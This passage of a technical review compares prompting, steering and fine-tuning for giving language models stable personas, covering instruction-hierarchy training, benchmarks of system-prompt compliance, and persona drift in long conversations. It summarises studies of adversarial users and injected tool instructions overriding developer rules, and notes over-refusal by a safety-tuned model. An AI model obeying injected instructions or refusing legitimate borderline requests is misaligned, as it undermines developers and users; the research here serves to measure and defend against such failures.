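After distillation alone, the F1 scores for the second reply were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After the full training they were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Qwen, which had the weakest persona after distillation, gained the most from the introspection stage. A developer who switches to a tuned model mid-conversation would create the same situation as this test. The published scores cover only the two trained versions, so they don't show whether a system prompt or steering would have done worse.

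### Robustness and coherence

Steering was robust to contrary instructions, but it made the model less coherent, as in earlier comparisons. When asked about vaccines, a Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced a long string of capitals and hyphenated words, while the version trained to be sarcastic gave a readable sarcastic answer.

The researchers asked GLM 4.5 Air which of two replies was more coherent, then repeated the question with the replies in the opposite order and kept only the judgements that stayed the same. The table gives the share of comparisons that the fully trained model won.

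| Full training compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

On Gemma, the 56.5 per cent result against prompting has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is close to a tie. The researchers had the impression that a prompted Gemma exaggerated its personas less than the other two models did. So prompting doesn't necessarily produce a caricature, and a developer can check whether it has by reading a few dozen replies.

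GLM 4.5 Air was also the teacher in the distillation stage, so it may have favoured the trained models partly because they had learned to write like it. The researchers acknowledge that model-based judging may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters. They also had to tune steering by hand, settling on strengths of 0.7, 4.0 and 525 for the three models, so steering's poor result on Qwen might partly reflect a bad setting. The conversations scored for persona or coherence had at most two turns. The training had little effect on standard capability scores except with the malicious persona.

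### Training a model to put the developer first

To keep a user's message from displacing a prompt, model makers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions take priority when two conflict. OpenAI's order, from highest priority to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI writes the system message, and a company building a product writes the developer message. A tool message is text that the model gets from a search engine or another program. The café assistant's prompt would therefore rank above users' messages and any web page the assistant reads.

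Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule exactly. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting down from the top. At each level the set of permitted replies becomes

$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if at least one reply satisfies both}\\[2pt] \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

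If the developer requires the model to mention the most serious weakness and the user asks for gentleness, the model should mention the weakness gently. If the user asks only for praise, the model can't follow both instructions, so it should disregard the user's request.

Under this rule the developer decides which requests count as legitimate by choosing what to constrain. The earlier café prompt banned polite praise, which makes it harder to be kind to the tired user. A better version would be: "Users may choose the tone. Whatever the tone, name the most serious weakness." A prompt can state such an exception in one line. A steering vector of fixed strength applies without exceptions, and a trained persona learns them only if the training data contains examples. Prompting therefore has an advantage for a persona that should yield to some users and not to others, which a test of persistence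 alone does not measure.

Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the hierarchy. Each task had a simple instruction at a high level of the hierarchy and a short program that checked whether the reply complied. A second model wrote lower-level messages intended to make GPT-5-Mini fail, and adjusted them as GPT-5-Mini improved. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing everything.

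Training for obedience raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and the score in conflicts between a developer and a user from 0.83 to 0.95. The model did slightly worse in ordinary use, and its manner evidently changed a little too. Its win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences about style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

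A developer with a public model can do something similar. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, built 9,544 pairs of replies from conflicts between two text-processing instructions. In one, the system prompt contains an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags (labels used in computing), and the user asks the model to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. The preferred reply puts tags around the user's message, and the rejected one swaps the letters.

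They trained two recent models on these pairs with DPO and tested them on realistic conflicts of other kinds. They measured each model's performance under conflict as a percentage of its performance on the same task without one. This percentage rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and by 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, while average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little. In a small fraction of cases, models trained on conflicts did better with a conflict than without one, which the researchers regard as a sign of over-defensiveness.

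The training examples contain nothing about character. A developer who runs several personas on one model could therefore train it once to follow system prompts and then write each persona as a prompt, which would keep the personas readable and easy to change. Chen and colleagues tested many kinds of instruction but not rich personas like those in *Open Character Training*, so it is unclear whether this would work as well as training each persona.

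### How well models follow the hierarchy

The results depend heavily on the model. In early 2025, Mu, Lu and colleagues tested ways to make models follow system prompts more reliably in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, using data based on real prompts from two public collections of custom chatbots. Models often overlooked the developer's rules or failed to resolve conflicts between those rules and the user's instructions. Realistic training data and classifier-free guidance, a close relative of contrastive decoding, both helped considerably, but the researchers concluded that existing techniques fell short.

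By 2026 some models did much better. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together. Every model followed at least 94 per cent of the instructions when nothing contradicted them, so the instructions weren't too hard. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 to 96 per cent across the models. Within the Gemma 4 family, the smallest model gave the system prompt no extra weight, and the extra weight grew with model size.

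The researchers also used steering to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the system prompt more often. On four of the conflicts, a suitable vector raised the share of usable replies that did so from 13 to 53 per cent. A developer could therefore steer the model towards following the prompt and use the prompt itself to describe the persona, though two of the eight arrangements they tested hardly improved.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including commercial ones, on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time. The researchers, who work at the security company HiddenLayer, also compared a plainly worded rule with a firmer version that included an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. The last two columns of the table below cover only direct challenges to the rule.

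| Model | All conflicts with users | Plain rule | Firmer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

Adding a few clauses to the prompt cut average failures by more than two thirds. This matters when comparing prompting with training, because the template that Maiya and colleagues wrapped around their constitutions didn't explain what to do if a user asked for a different style. A developer whose model drops its persona should add such an explanation before paying for a fine-tune. Larger models don't necessarily keep to a persona better. Qwen 3 235B did much worse than Gemma 4 31B, despite having far more parameters.

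Models are slightly more likely to break a system prompt's rule when a user's request conflicts with it by accident than when the user challenges it openly. In one case the system prompt bans the word "example", and the user innocently asks for "a couple of examples". Models kept to the rules 83.1 per cent of the time with indirect requests like this and 85.8 per cent with open challenges. For one Grok model the gap was 10 points. An open challenge makes the conflict obvious, but with an ordinary request the model has to notice it for itself.

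The kind of rule also matters. Models did best at keeping to permitted topics and attitudes, averaging 93.8 per cent, which is encouraging for simple personas. They managed only 68.7 per cent when the system prompt required them to retain certain details from a record. That is closer to what the café assistant has to do when a user wants a summary without the bad news.

Text that a model reads while working can also displace a persona. When a tool's output contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's task, average compliance fell to 69.6 per cent, and to 49.8 per cent for rules about format. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of these instructions, while Qwen 3 235B resisted about one in twenty. A café assistant that reads web pages therefore needs separate tests on pages that contain contrary instructions.

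These benchmarks mostly test whether a model follows rules, because a program or a judge with clear criteria can check that. A model can follow a rule such as staying on topic in every reply and still flatter the user. Each test also uses a single user message. The high scores for GPT 5.4 and Gemma 4 refute the claim that any later instruction overrides a prompt, but they don't show that a prompted disposition would hold up as well.

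### Safety prompts and safety training

A small student experiment compared prompting with training in a setting where the developer's wishes often conflict with the user's. The student used two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, each with about 8 billion parameters. One had no extensive safety training, and the other, RealSafe-R1, had been further trained to refuse harmful requests. The student tried three system prompts, alone and in combination: a few sentences about being helpful and harmless, eight general principles, and about thirty specific rules.

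With suitable prompts, the model without extensive safety training came within 5 per cent of RealSafe's refusal rate on 200 harmful requests. On 150 borderline requests that a model should answer, it refused between a tenth and a fifth as often as RealSafe, and on 50 harder ones about half as often. RealSafe refused almost all of the harder ones, including questions a company might ask when testing its own spam filter.

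The two models came from different base models, so safety training wasn't the only difference between them. Each test had only three runs, the results varied widely, and the student did not claim statistical significance. RealSafe's training may simply have been overcautious. The harmful requests were also plain questions that didn't try to talk the model out of its instructions. The experiment suggests that a prompt can match one instance of safety training against straightforward misuse, but it provides no evidence about determined attackers.

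Attackers can defeat trained behaviour too. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini resisted 63.8 per cent of attempts to break its obedience before extra training and 88.2 per cent afterwards, when the people attacking it adapted to its answers. Even innocent requests can override trained behaviour. OLMo 2, for example, sometimes failed to refuse when the user added a word limit. If breaking a rule once could do serious damage, neither a prompt nor a fine-tune is enough protection by itself.

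### Testing for overrides

A developer can reduce the risk of a false pass by writing separate tests for the three situations. When a user asks for another style, the model should change its tone and keep the substance. Ordinary tasks that conflict with the persona, such as the upbeat summary, should also leave the substance intact. The tests for deliberate attempts to break the persona should preferably come from somebody who didn't write the prompt. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) puts the conflicting instructions in different languages, which is worth copying if the product's users write in more than one language.

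The number of tests needed depends on how serious a failure would be. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $0.99^n$, which is 37 per cent after 100 tests and about 5 per cent after 300. So 300 tests without a failure are reasonable evidence that fewer than one in a hundred similar messages will break the persona. This calculation doesn't apply to adversaries, who can keep trying messages until they find one that works.

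*IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that models judging two replies often prefer the one that follows the user and breaks the system prompt. On examples built from simple conflicts of this kind, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who asks such a judge which reply is better could reject a prompt that works and keep one that fails. McCauley and colleagues instead gave their judges detailed criteria for each rule, and the verdicts matched human labels on all 300 replies they checked. For the café assistant, the judge should therefore answer a narrow question, such as whether the reply says the rent is too high.

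## Whether an assigned character lasts through a long conversation

A model can also depart from its persona within one conversation, gradually or early on, without being asked to. This is called persona drift. The café assistant might name the rent as the main problem in its first reply and then, forty messages later, call a second loan an exciting opportunity, although the user never asked it to be nicer. Single-message tests of overrides can't detect this, so drift is a likely source of false passes.

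### Eight rounds of conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chat model talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant being tested, each with its own system prompt. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and paired each with a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. After an eight-round conversation, they went back to each round, replaced the simulated user's message with the test question, and scored the assistant's new answer, so that testing one round did not affect the others.

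In 200 conversations between two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, each with its own system prompt, the copy acting as the assistant followed its prompt significantly less by the eighth round. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it knew only through that copy's messages. For example, an assistant told to speak French would tend to speak less French and become more joyful if its partner was relentlessly joyful.

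The researchers suspected the attention mechanism. When a model produces a token, it spreads attention over all the earlier tokens, in weights that add up to 1. If $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight on token $j$ once the context has $t$ tokens, and the system prompt is the first $|s|$ of them, the prompt's share is

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{|s|}\alpha_{t,j}$$

If models spread attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would get 20 per cent of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2 per cent in one of 10,000. Li and colleagues tracked the prompt's actual share, $\pi(t)$, in one part of a smaller Llama 2 model. The share stayed almost level while the assistant wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next, a pattern they call attention decay. In a simplified mathematical model, they showed that a language model's own text stays in the same narrow region of activation space as its prompt, while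 text from someone else widens that region.

Drift and attention decay occurred together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. To explore the link, the researchers built a method called split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to compensate:

$$\alpha'_{t,j}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{t,j} & \text{if } j\le |s|\\[6pt] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{t,j} & \text{if } j>|s|\end{cases}$$

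With $\pi=0.1$ and $k=0.5$, for example, the prompt's share rises to 0.32. Each prompt token gets about 3.2 times its former weight, and each token outside the prompt keeps about three quarters of its own.

These interventions can make a model less capable, so Li and colleagues compared methods at settings that lowered scores on a general knowledge test by the same amount. Split-softmax kept the assistant at least as close to its prompt as two alternatives did. One alternative, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, worked better late in the conversation but used up context. The other, classifier-free guidance, was very effective in the first round but much less so in later ones. Classifier-free guidance is closely related to contrastive decoding, so a developer who uses contrastive decoding to strengthen a prompt should also test it in long conversations.

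The success of split-softmax only weakly supports the attention-decay explanation, because giving the prompt more attention would probably strengthen its effect whatever had weakened it. The models also date from 2023 and were trained much less to follow system prompts than current models are.

### Back to the default persona

Newer models drift too, though over longer conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The models had between 4 and 49 billion parameters, apart from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size is not public. Each conversation lasted over 100 rounds. In half the conversations, the simulated user interviewed the character about itself, and in the other half it asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

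The researchers cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the whole conversation, and asked the model the same test questions at each point. Another model judged how well the replies matched the character's knowledge and style, and whether they stayed in character. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user wanted ordinary help. The larger drop is more relevant to the café assistant, because its users mostly want ordinary help.

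As the conversations went on, each model's answers to a personality questionnaire consistently moved away from the character's profile and towards the answers it gave with no persona. The longest conversations took up no more than about three quarters of any model's context window, so the prompt was still in the context.

Some of this fading was useful. At first, the models followed general instructions less well and refused fewer unsafe requests with a persona than without one. In the interviews, both differences shrank as the persona weakened. A developer who has added a persona to a working assistant may therefore lose little when it fades, though one who wants a persona for entertainment may want it to last.

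Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, measured the same return to the default with two speaking styles that a developer might plausibly want. One system prompt asked for sarcastic but sound advice, and the other asked for a cold, machine-like tone. The researchers replayed 100 fixed scripts of 100 user messages each, with each persona and with none, on three models. A judge model, calibrated on human ratings, scored every reply from 1 to 7 on qualities such as empathy and inappropriateness.

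For a given quality, let $Y_{i,c}$ be the score of reply $i$ with persona $c$, and $Y_{i,0}$ the score of the reply to the same message with no persona. The distance from the default is

$$D_{i,c}=\lvert Y_{i,c}-Y_{i,0}\rvert$$

averaged over the qualities that the persona should affect. The last column below divides the late distance by the early one.

| Persona | Model | Early distance | Late distance | Share remaining |
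|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 42% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 39% |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 96% |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 72% |
| Cold | GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 81% |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 85% |

Gemini was almost as sarcastic at the end as at the beginning, so drift is evidently not inevitable. In a separate set of 100 trials, Gemini accepted a deliberately harmful persona every time, whereas GPT-4o mini always refused or softened it. A model that keeps an abrasive persona may simply be less likely to reject personas in general, though one model is too few to establish that.

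Personas also faded faster in some subjects than in others. Over 100 messages, the sarcastic persona moved 0.67 points closer to the default in conversations about entertainment, and 1.55 points closer in those about finance, medicine and mental health. For the cold persona, the shifts were 0.29 and 0.62 points respectively. The café assistant works in one of the subjects where personas faded faster, so a test on lighter topics would underestimate how much its persona fades.

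Reani and colleagues attribute the drift to the habits that providers train into their models. That fits the direction of the change, but their software also used a sliding window for long conversations, which usually means dropping the oldest messages. The models may have lost their own early sarcastic replies, which would have served as examples of how to continue. The sliding window can't be enough to cause the drift by itself, though, because Gemini kept its sarcasm with the same setup.

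### Why this favours training

If prompted personas drift towards the default, changing the default looks like the obvious remedy. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $u$ the user's latest message and $s$ the system prompt. The experiments suggest that, as $h$ grows longer, replies often become more like those from the same model without the prompt:

$$p_\theta(y\mid s,h,u)\;\text{ moves towards }\;p_\theta(y\mid h,u)$$

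Fine-tuning replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$, and the developer aims to make $p_{\theta'}(y\mid h,u)$ candid without a system prompt. If the training succeeds, a model that drifts back to its default behaviour will still be candid. Its candour also won't depend on continued attention to a prompt.

This is a good argument, but it goes beyond what these experiments tested. All three gave the model its persona through a prompt, so none shows how well a fine-tuned persona would have lasted over the same conversations. The trained personas in *Open Character Training* persisted after a first reply in the default persona, which is encouraging, but that test ended with the second reply. The argument also assumes that replies drawn from $p_{\theta'}(y\mid h,u)$ stay candid whatever $h$ contains, but a long history can change a model's behaviour even when it has no assigned persona.

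### Trained personas after long coding sessions

A commercial assistant's default persona is also trained, probably at greater expense than any other. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *CONTEXTECHO* whether that persona survives long programming sessions. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At chosen points they copied the session, told the model to set the task aside, and asked something unrelated, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They then discarded the copy.

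Asked this at the start of a conversation, many models answer that they have no preferences. After hours of coding, the same model may reply that it likes Python. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). To separate the effect of the session from that of length, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns. With $J$ as the judge's score and $\mathcal{P}$ as the set of questions, the drift gap is

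$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\big(J_p^{\text{filler}}-J_p^{\text{session}}\big)$$

They tested 23 models on one of the sessions, which contained 1,242 messages from the user. For 17 of them the gap was at least 0.30 points. Five results show the range:

| Model | After filler | After the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
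| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A model can show a small gap between the two conditions without keeping its persona. Llama 3.3 scored well in both, but Opus 4.1 scored so low after filler that its score had little room to fall.

The 17 of 23 result has limited scope. All 23 models read the same transcript from Claude Code, so most of them were continuing a conversation that another model had started. This resembles a product that switches models halfway through, and it may not show how each model drifts in its own conversations.

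The analysis of all 57 sessions, which mainly used Claude Sonnet 5, found a much smaller average gap of about 0.17 points. Ding and colleagues had five families of model score the answers, and the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 depending on the family. The consensus was 0.04, about 1 per cent of the scale. The differences between models were more consistent, with all five families finding more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 almost none, so newer models don't consistently drift less.

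Admitting to a favourite programming language is also a mild lapse, and some developers would prefer it. The models didn't forget that they were AI systems, and their answers to questions such as "Who are you?" hardly changed. But the drift had some practical effects. When four Claude models were told to output only a single command, they broke the format more often after a real session than after filler, and in three sessions their typical replies were 1.5 to 10 times as long. Newer models often did well on strict formats despite the drift.

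The study therefore provides good evidence that a long conversation can shift a trained persona, but weaker evidence about how much damage this does. It does show that training does not guarantee a stable character.

### Early drift and the attention explanation

In the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. This suggests that attention decay isn't the whole explanation, since it should make drift grow as the conversation gets longer. In a finer test of the start of one session, some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

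This evidence has two limitations. The main analysis showed the models a fixed amount of recent text at every checkpoint, so the context didn't grow during the session. A repeat of the test with whole sessions found a change of 0.01 points from beginning to end, but with an uncertainty range of −0.17 to 0.18. Comparing each session with filler of equal length also removes any drift caused by length alone. Attention decay may therefore still weaken system prompts, but it can't easily explain why a trained persona changes, because that persona doesn't depend on text at the start of the context.

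Imitation may be a better explanation. A coding session contains hundreds of replies in a direct, confident voice, and these can act as in-context examples. Imitation would explain why shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced about as much drift as the real history, while meaningless text did not. It would also explain why, in the same model, transcripts from Claude Code produced about twice as much drift as transcripts from Codex. That difference is between two collections of sessions, and the researchers don't claim that the choice of agent caused it.

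Coding agents regularly replace the older part of a session with a summary, a step known as compaction. On average, this did little to restore the persona, though a developer might hope it would do so by removing the unwanted examples. Across 169 compactions, the average change in the gap was only −0.03 points.

A model can also drift towards its conversation partner by imitating it. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of one model debated, their replies ended up with a style and content characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's style and content, but not equally. Claude Haiku changed little and drew others towards it, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This fits the finding by Li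 and colleagues that an assistant picked up its partner's instructions.

When a second model plays the user in an experiment, some of the recorded drift from the assigned character may be the assistant adapting to a partner that writes like a chatbot. Real users write differently, and a frightened or elated user might affect the assistant more strongly.

### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

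Researchers can also observe drift along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default persona from roles such as bards and ghosts. Ko and Geiping, summarising Lu and colleagues, write that models move along this axis during long conversations, particularly when the conversation turns to the model's own nature or the user is emotionally vulnerable. Ko and Geiping also cite an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, neither of which had been given an unusual persona, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols.

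Activation capping is a way to limit such movement. Let $a$ be a vector of length 1 that points towards the assistant end of the axis, and let $\tau$ be the lowest position the developer will allow. At each token the software computes

$$h'=h+\max(0,\;\tau-a\cdot h)\,a$$

where $h$ here is the activation, as in the earlier formulas for steering. If the activation is still on the assistant's side of $\tau$, nothing changes. If it has moved past $\tau$, the software pushes it back to the limit. Ordinary steering pushes all the time, so capping should interfere less with replies that were never going to drift.

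Capping along this axis protects the default persona but could work against an assigned one. A cap would pull a bard back towards an ordinary assistant, but it would probably affect a candid reviewer less, because that role is closer to the default. The developer could also combine the two methods by training the model to be candid and then setting $\tau$ from the tuned model's activations.

All this requires access to the model's activations, and one direction may not capture every kind of drift. When Ding and colleagues steered a model along one axis, the score for its answers didn't return to its earlier level. Before relying on a cap, a developer should check that the model's position along the axis changes when its behaviour does.

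### Reminders placed in the conversation

Developers who can change only the context can restate the persona during the conversation. Ding and colleagues tried inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. Its first message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. Its second asks for a one-line command and gives an example. A scripted assistant reply follows each message.

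The anchor raised scores close to the maximum on nearly all the models. In a test on ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the researchers compared it with other insertions of a similar shape:

| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Request for short headings | 1.90 |
| Request for unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Request for numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, given twice without the example | 2.99 |

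The three requests unrelated to the persona produced between a quarter and nearly half of the anchor's improvement, so any brief, orderly exchange seems to interrupt the style of the session. The rest came from the anchor's content, which comes close to stating the answers. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally say so when asked what code it finds beautiful.

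"Restored" is also not quite accurate for Opus 4.1, because the anchor evidently gave it a new manner. The model scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the coding session, so there was no measurable drift to undo, yet it scored 2.77 with the anchor. This may be good news for developers, because it means a few sentences late in the context can set a persona as well as repair one.

Where the reminder goes seems to matter. In four Claude models, the anchor worked better in the conversation than a version of the reminder did in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points. One hundred messages after a single insertion, Sonnet 5's score was still near the maximum, whereas restating the goal of the session soon lost its effect. The improvement in output format was less specific to the anchor. On four strict formats that the anchor didn't mention, Sonnet 5 passed 82 per cent of tests with no insertion,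 90 per cent with the anchor and 89 per cent after the request for unit conversions.

### Correcting what has changed

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies for drift in a persona assigned by a prompt. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The 1,200 conversations each had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's behaviour on an 18-item questionnaire, scored from 0 to 54.

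Without any remedy, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, and after 14 replies the student showed almost no symptoms. The researchers tried a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and reinjection, which repeats the full description of the persona. They inserted each either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had changed by more than a set amount. In a fifth condition, a separate model read the latest ratings and wrote a correction for the behaviours that had changed. Each insertion stayed in the context only for the student's next reply.

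| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline | Reduction in the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% | 20% |
| Reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% | 20% |
| Reinjection, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% | 34% |
| Reinjection, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% | 33% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% | 61% |

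The fourth column gives the paper's reported rates of decline after the second of the seven ratings, because no remedy could have had an effect before then. The last column, calculated from the average scores, covers the whole conversation. The two columns differ most for the specific correction, since much of the fall happened before anybody intervened. The untreated conversations lost 20 points, roughly 8 of them by the second rating, which is another sign that drift can start early.

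Waiting for drift before intervening gave no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. The students drifted so often that waiting didn't reduce the number of insertions. A developer who only wants to know when to repeat the prompt can therefore skip the monitoring and repeat it every few messages. The repetition adds to the running costs of prompting, but only slightly for a short persona.

The specific correction did best by a wide margin, but the test favoured it. The model that wrote the corrections saw the current and intended score for each questionnaire item, and the judges measured success with the same questionnaire. Corrections aimed at 18 listed symptoms would improve the scores for those symptoms, but they may do less for parts of the character that the questionnaire doesn't cover. The method also needs a good list of what to look for, which is easier to write for a medical condition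 than for candour.

The other remedies may have done so poorly because their insertions were temporary. With reinjection on the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals that included an insertion and fell by an average of 5.2 across those that didn't. The second average includes the steep early decline, so the contrast overstates the effect. Still, an insertion that stayed in the conversation, like the anchor, might have worked for longer.

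The lost points may also not all have been drift. Each rating covered just two of the student's replies, and a student with ADHD might show no symptoms in two replies. The friend's later questions may have given the student fewer chances to show them. This would affect all the conditions, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between remedies.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Abdulhai and colleagues tried training as a remedy in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewarding models for staying consistent with the persona over whole conversations. According to Leins and colleagues, this reduced inconsistency in simulated people by more than 55 per cent. Comparing that figure with the 35 to 38 per cent for reinjection and the 87 per cent for specific corrections doesn't establish that a clever prompt beats training.

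The 87 and 55 per cent reductions measure different things. The 87 per cent is for how fast a questionnaire score fell during the later part of a conversation. The 55 per cent is for how often or how badly a persona contradicted itself, according to the measures that also served as the training reward. Even a single experiment can produce very different percentages, as the 87 and 61 per cent for specific corrections show, so ranking different experiments by such figures is unreliable.

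A percentage reduction also depends on how much drift there was to begin with. A method that cuts drift from 2 points to 0.5 has a larger percentage reduction than one that cuts it from 20 points to 10 (75% against 50%), but it removes far less drift. These studies also used different personas, models and conversation lengths. Only an experiment that used each method to give the same model the same persona, and measured the results over the same conversations, could show which works best.

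Reinjection and anchors are still worth trying before multi-turn reinforcement learning, if only to find out how much drift remains. None of the prompt-based remedies that Leins and colleagues tested eliminated drift, so a developer may end up training the model anyway.

### Finding the cause in a particular product

To learn which remedy is likely to help, a developer can replay real users' messages with and without the system prompt, as Reani and colleagues did with their scripts. At several points in each conversation, the software inserts the same test message, such as a new business plan with an excessive rent, and records whether the reply mentions the rent. The replayed conversations will be slightly artificial because the users were responding to different answers.

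Suppose the assistant mentions the rent in 95 per cent of replies early on and in 60 per cent after fifty messages. If the unprompted model stays at 50 per cent throughout, the assistant is returning to its default, and either repeating the prompt or training the model to be candid by default should help. If the unprompted model falls from 50 to 20 per cent over the same conversations, the conversation history is making the model less candid. A trained persona might well decline in the same way, so the developer should try a reminder near the end of the context before paying for a fine-tune.

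Judges need a narrow question here, as they do in tests for overrides. When the judges in *CONTEXTECHO* scored Sonnet 5's general manner, they couldn't agree on whether it had drifted at all, but those who rated specific symptoms for Leins and colleagues agreed closely.

Developers can use the product's records to decide how long the test conversations need to be. The 100-round conversations that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used were longer than 99.99 per cent of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. If hardly any of the café assistant's conversations pass twenty messages, a persona that fades after fifty will cause few failures. But conversations with a companion or a coding agent may reach fifty messages every day.

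## What each method changes besides the intended trait

The tests for overrides and drift measure only the trait the developer wanted. A candid café assistant should still know its tax rules, add up a column of figures and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can do several kinds of lasting damage to a model, though a developer can avoid much of it. A prompt or a steering vector can also make a model less accurate or less safe for as long as it is in use. The fourth premise of the argument for prompting first, that prompts, examples and steering can't damage such abilities because they leave the weights alone, is therefore only partly right.

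### New facts in the training data

A language model learns most of its facts when it is first trained on raw text, but the replies in an SFT data set may contain facts it hasn't learned. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model unfamiliar facts through SFT makes it more likely to get other facts wrong. One explanation is that SFT rewards a confident answer in every example, whether or not the model has any basis for it. Suppose a consultant's frank reply gives the typical rent for cafés in one small town. A model that never learned this figure can lower its loss by memorising it, or by becoming more likely to state figures it can't support.

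Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They asked the model each question several times with different in-context examples, and called a fact known if the answer was always right and unknown if it was never right. They then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts left out of the training data. Accuracy reached 93 per cent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorised the unknown facts.

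| Training | Final accuracy on the new facts | Final accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT on known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| The same, with self-distillation | about 93% or more | 91% |
| Standard SFT on known facts only | – | 96% |

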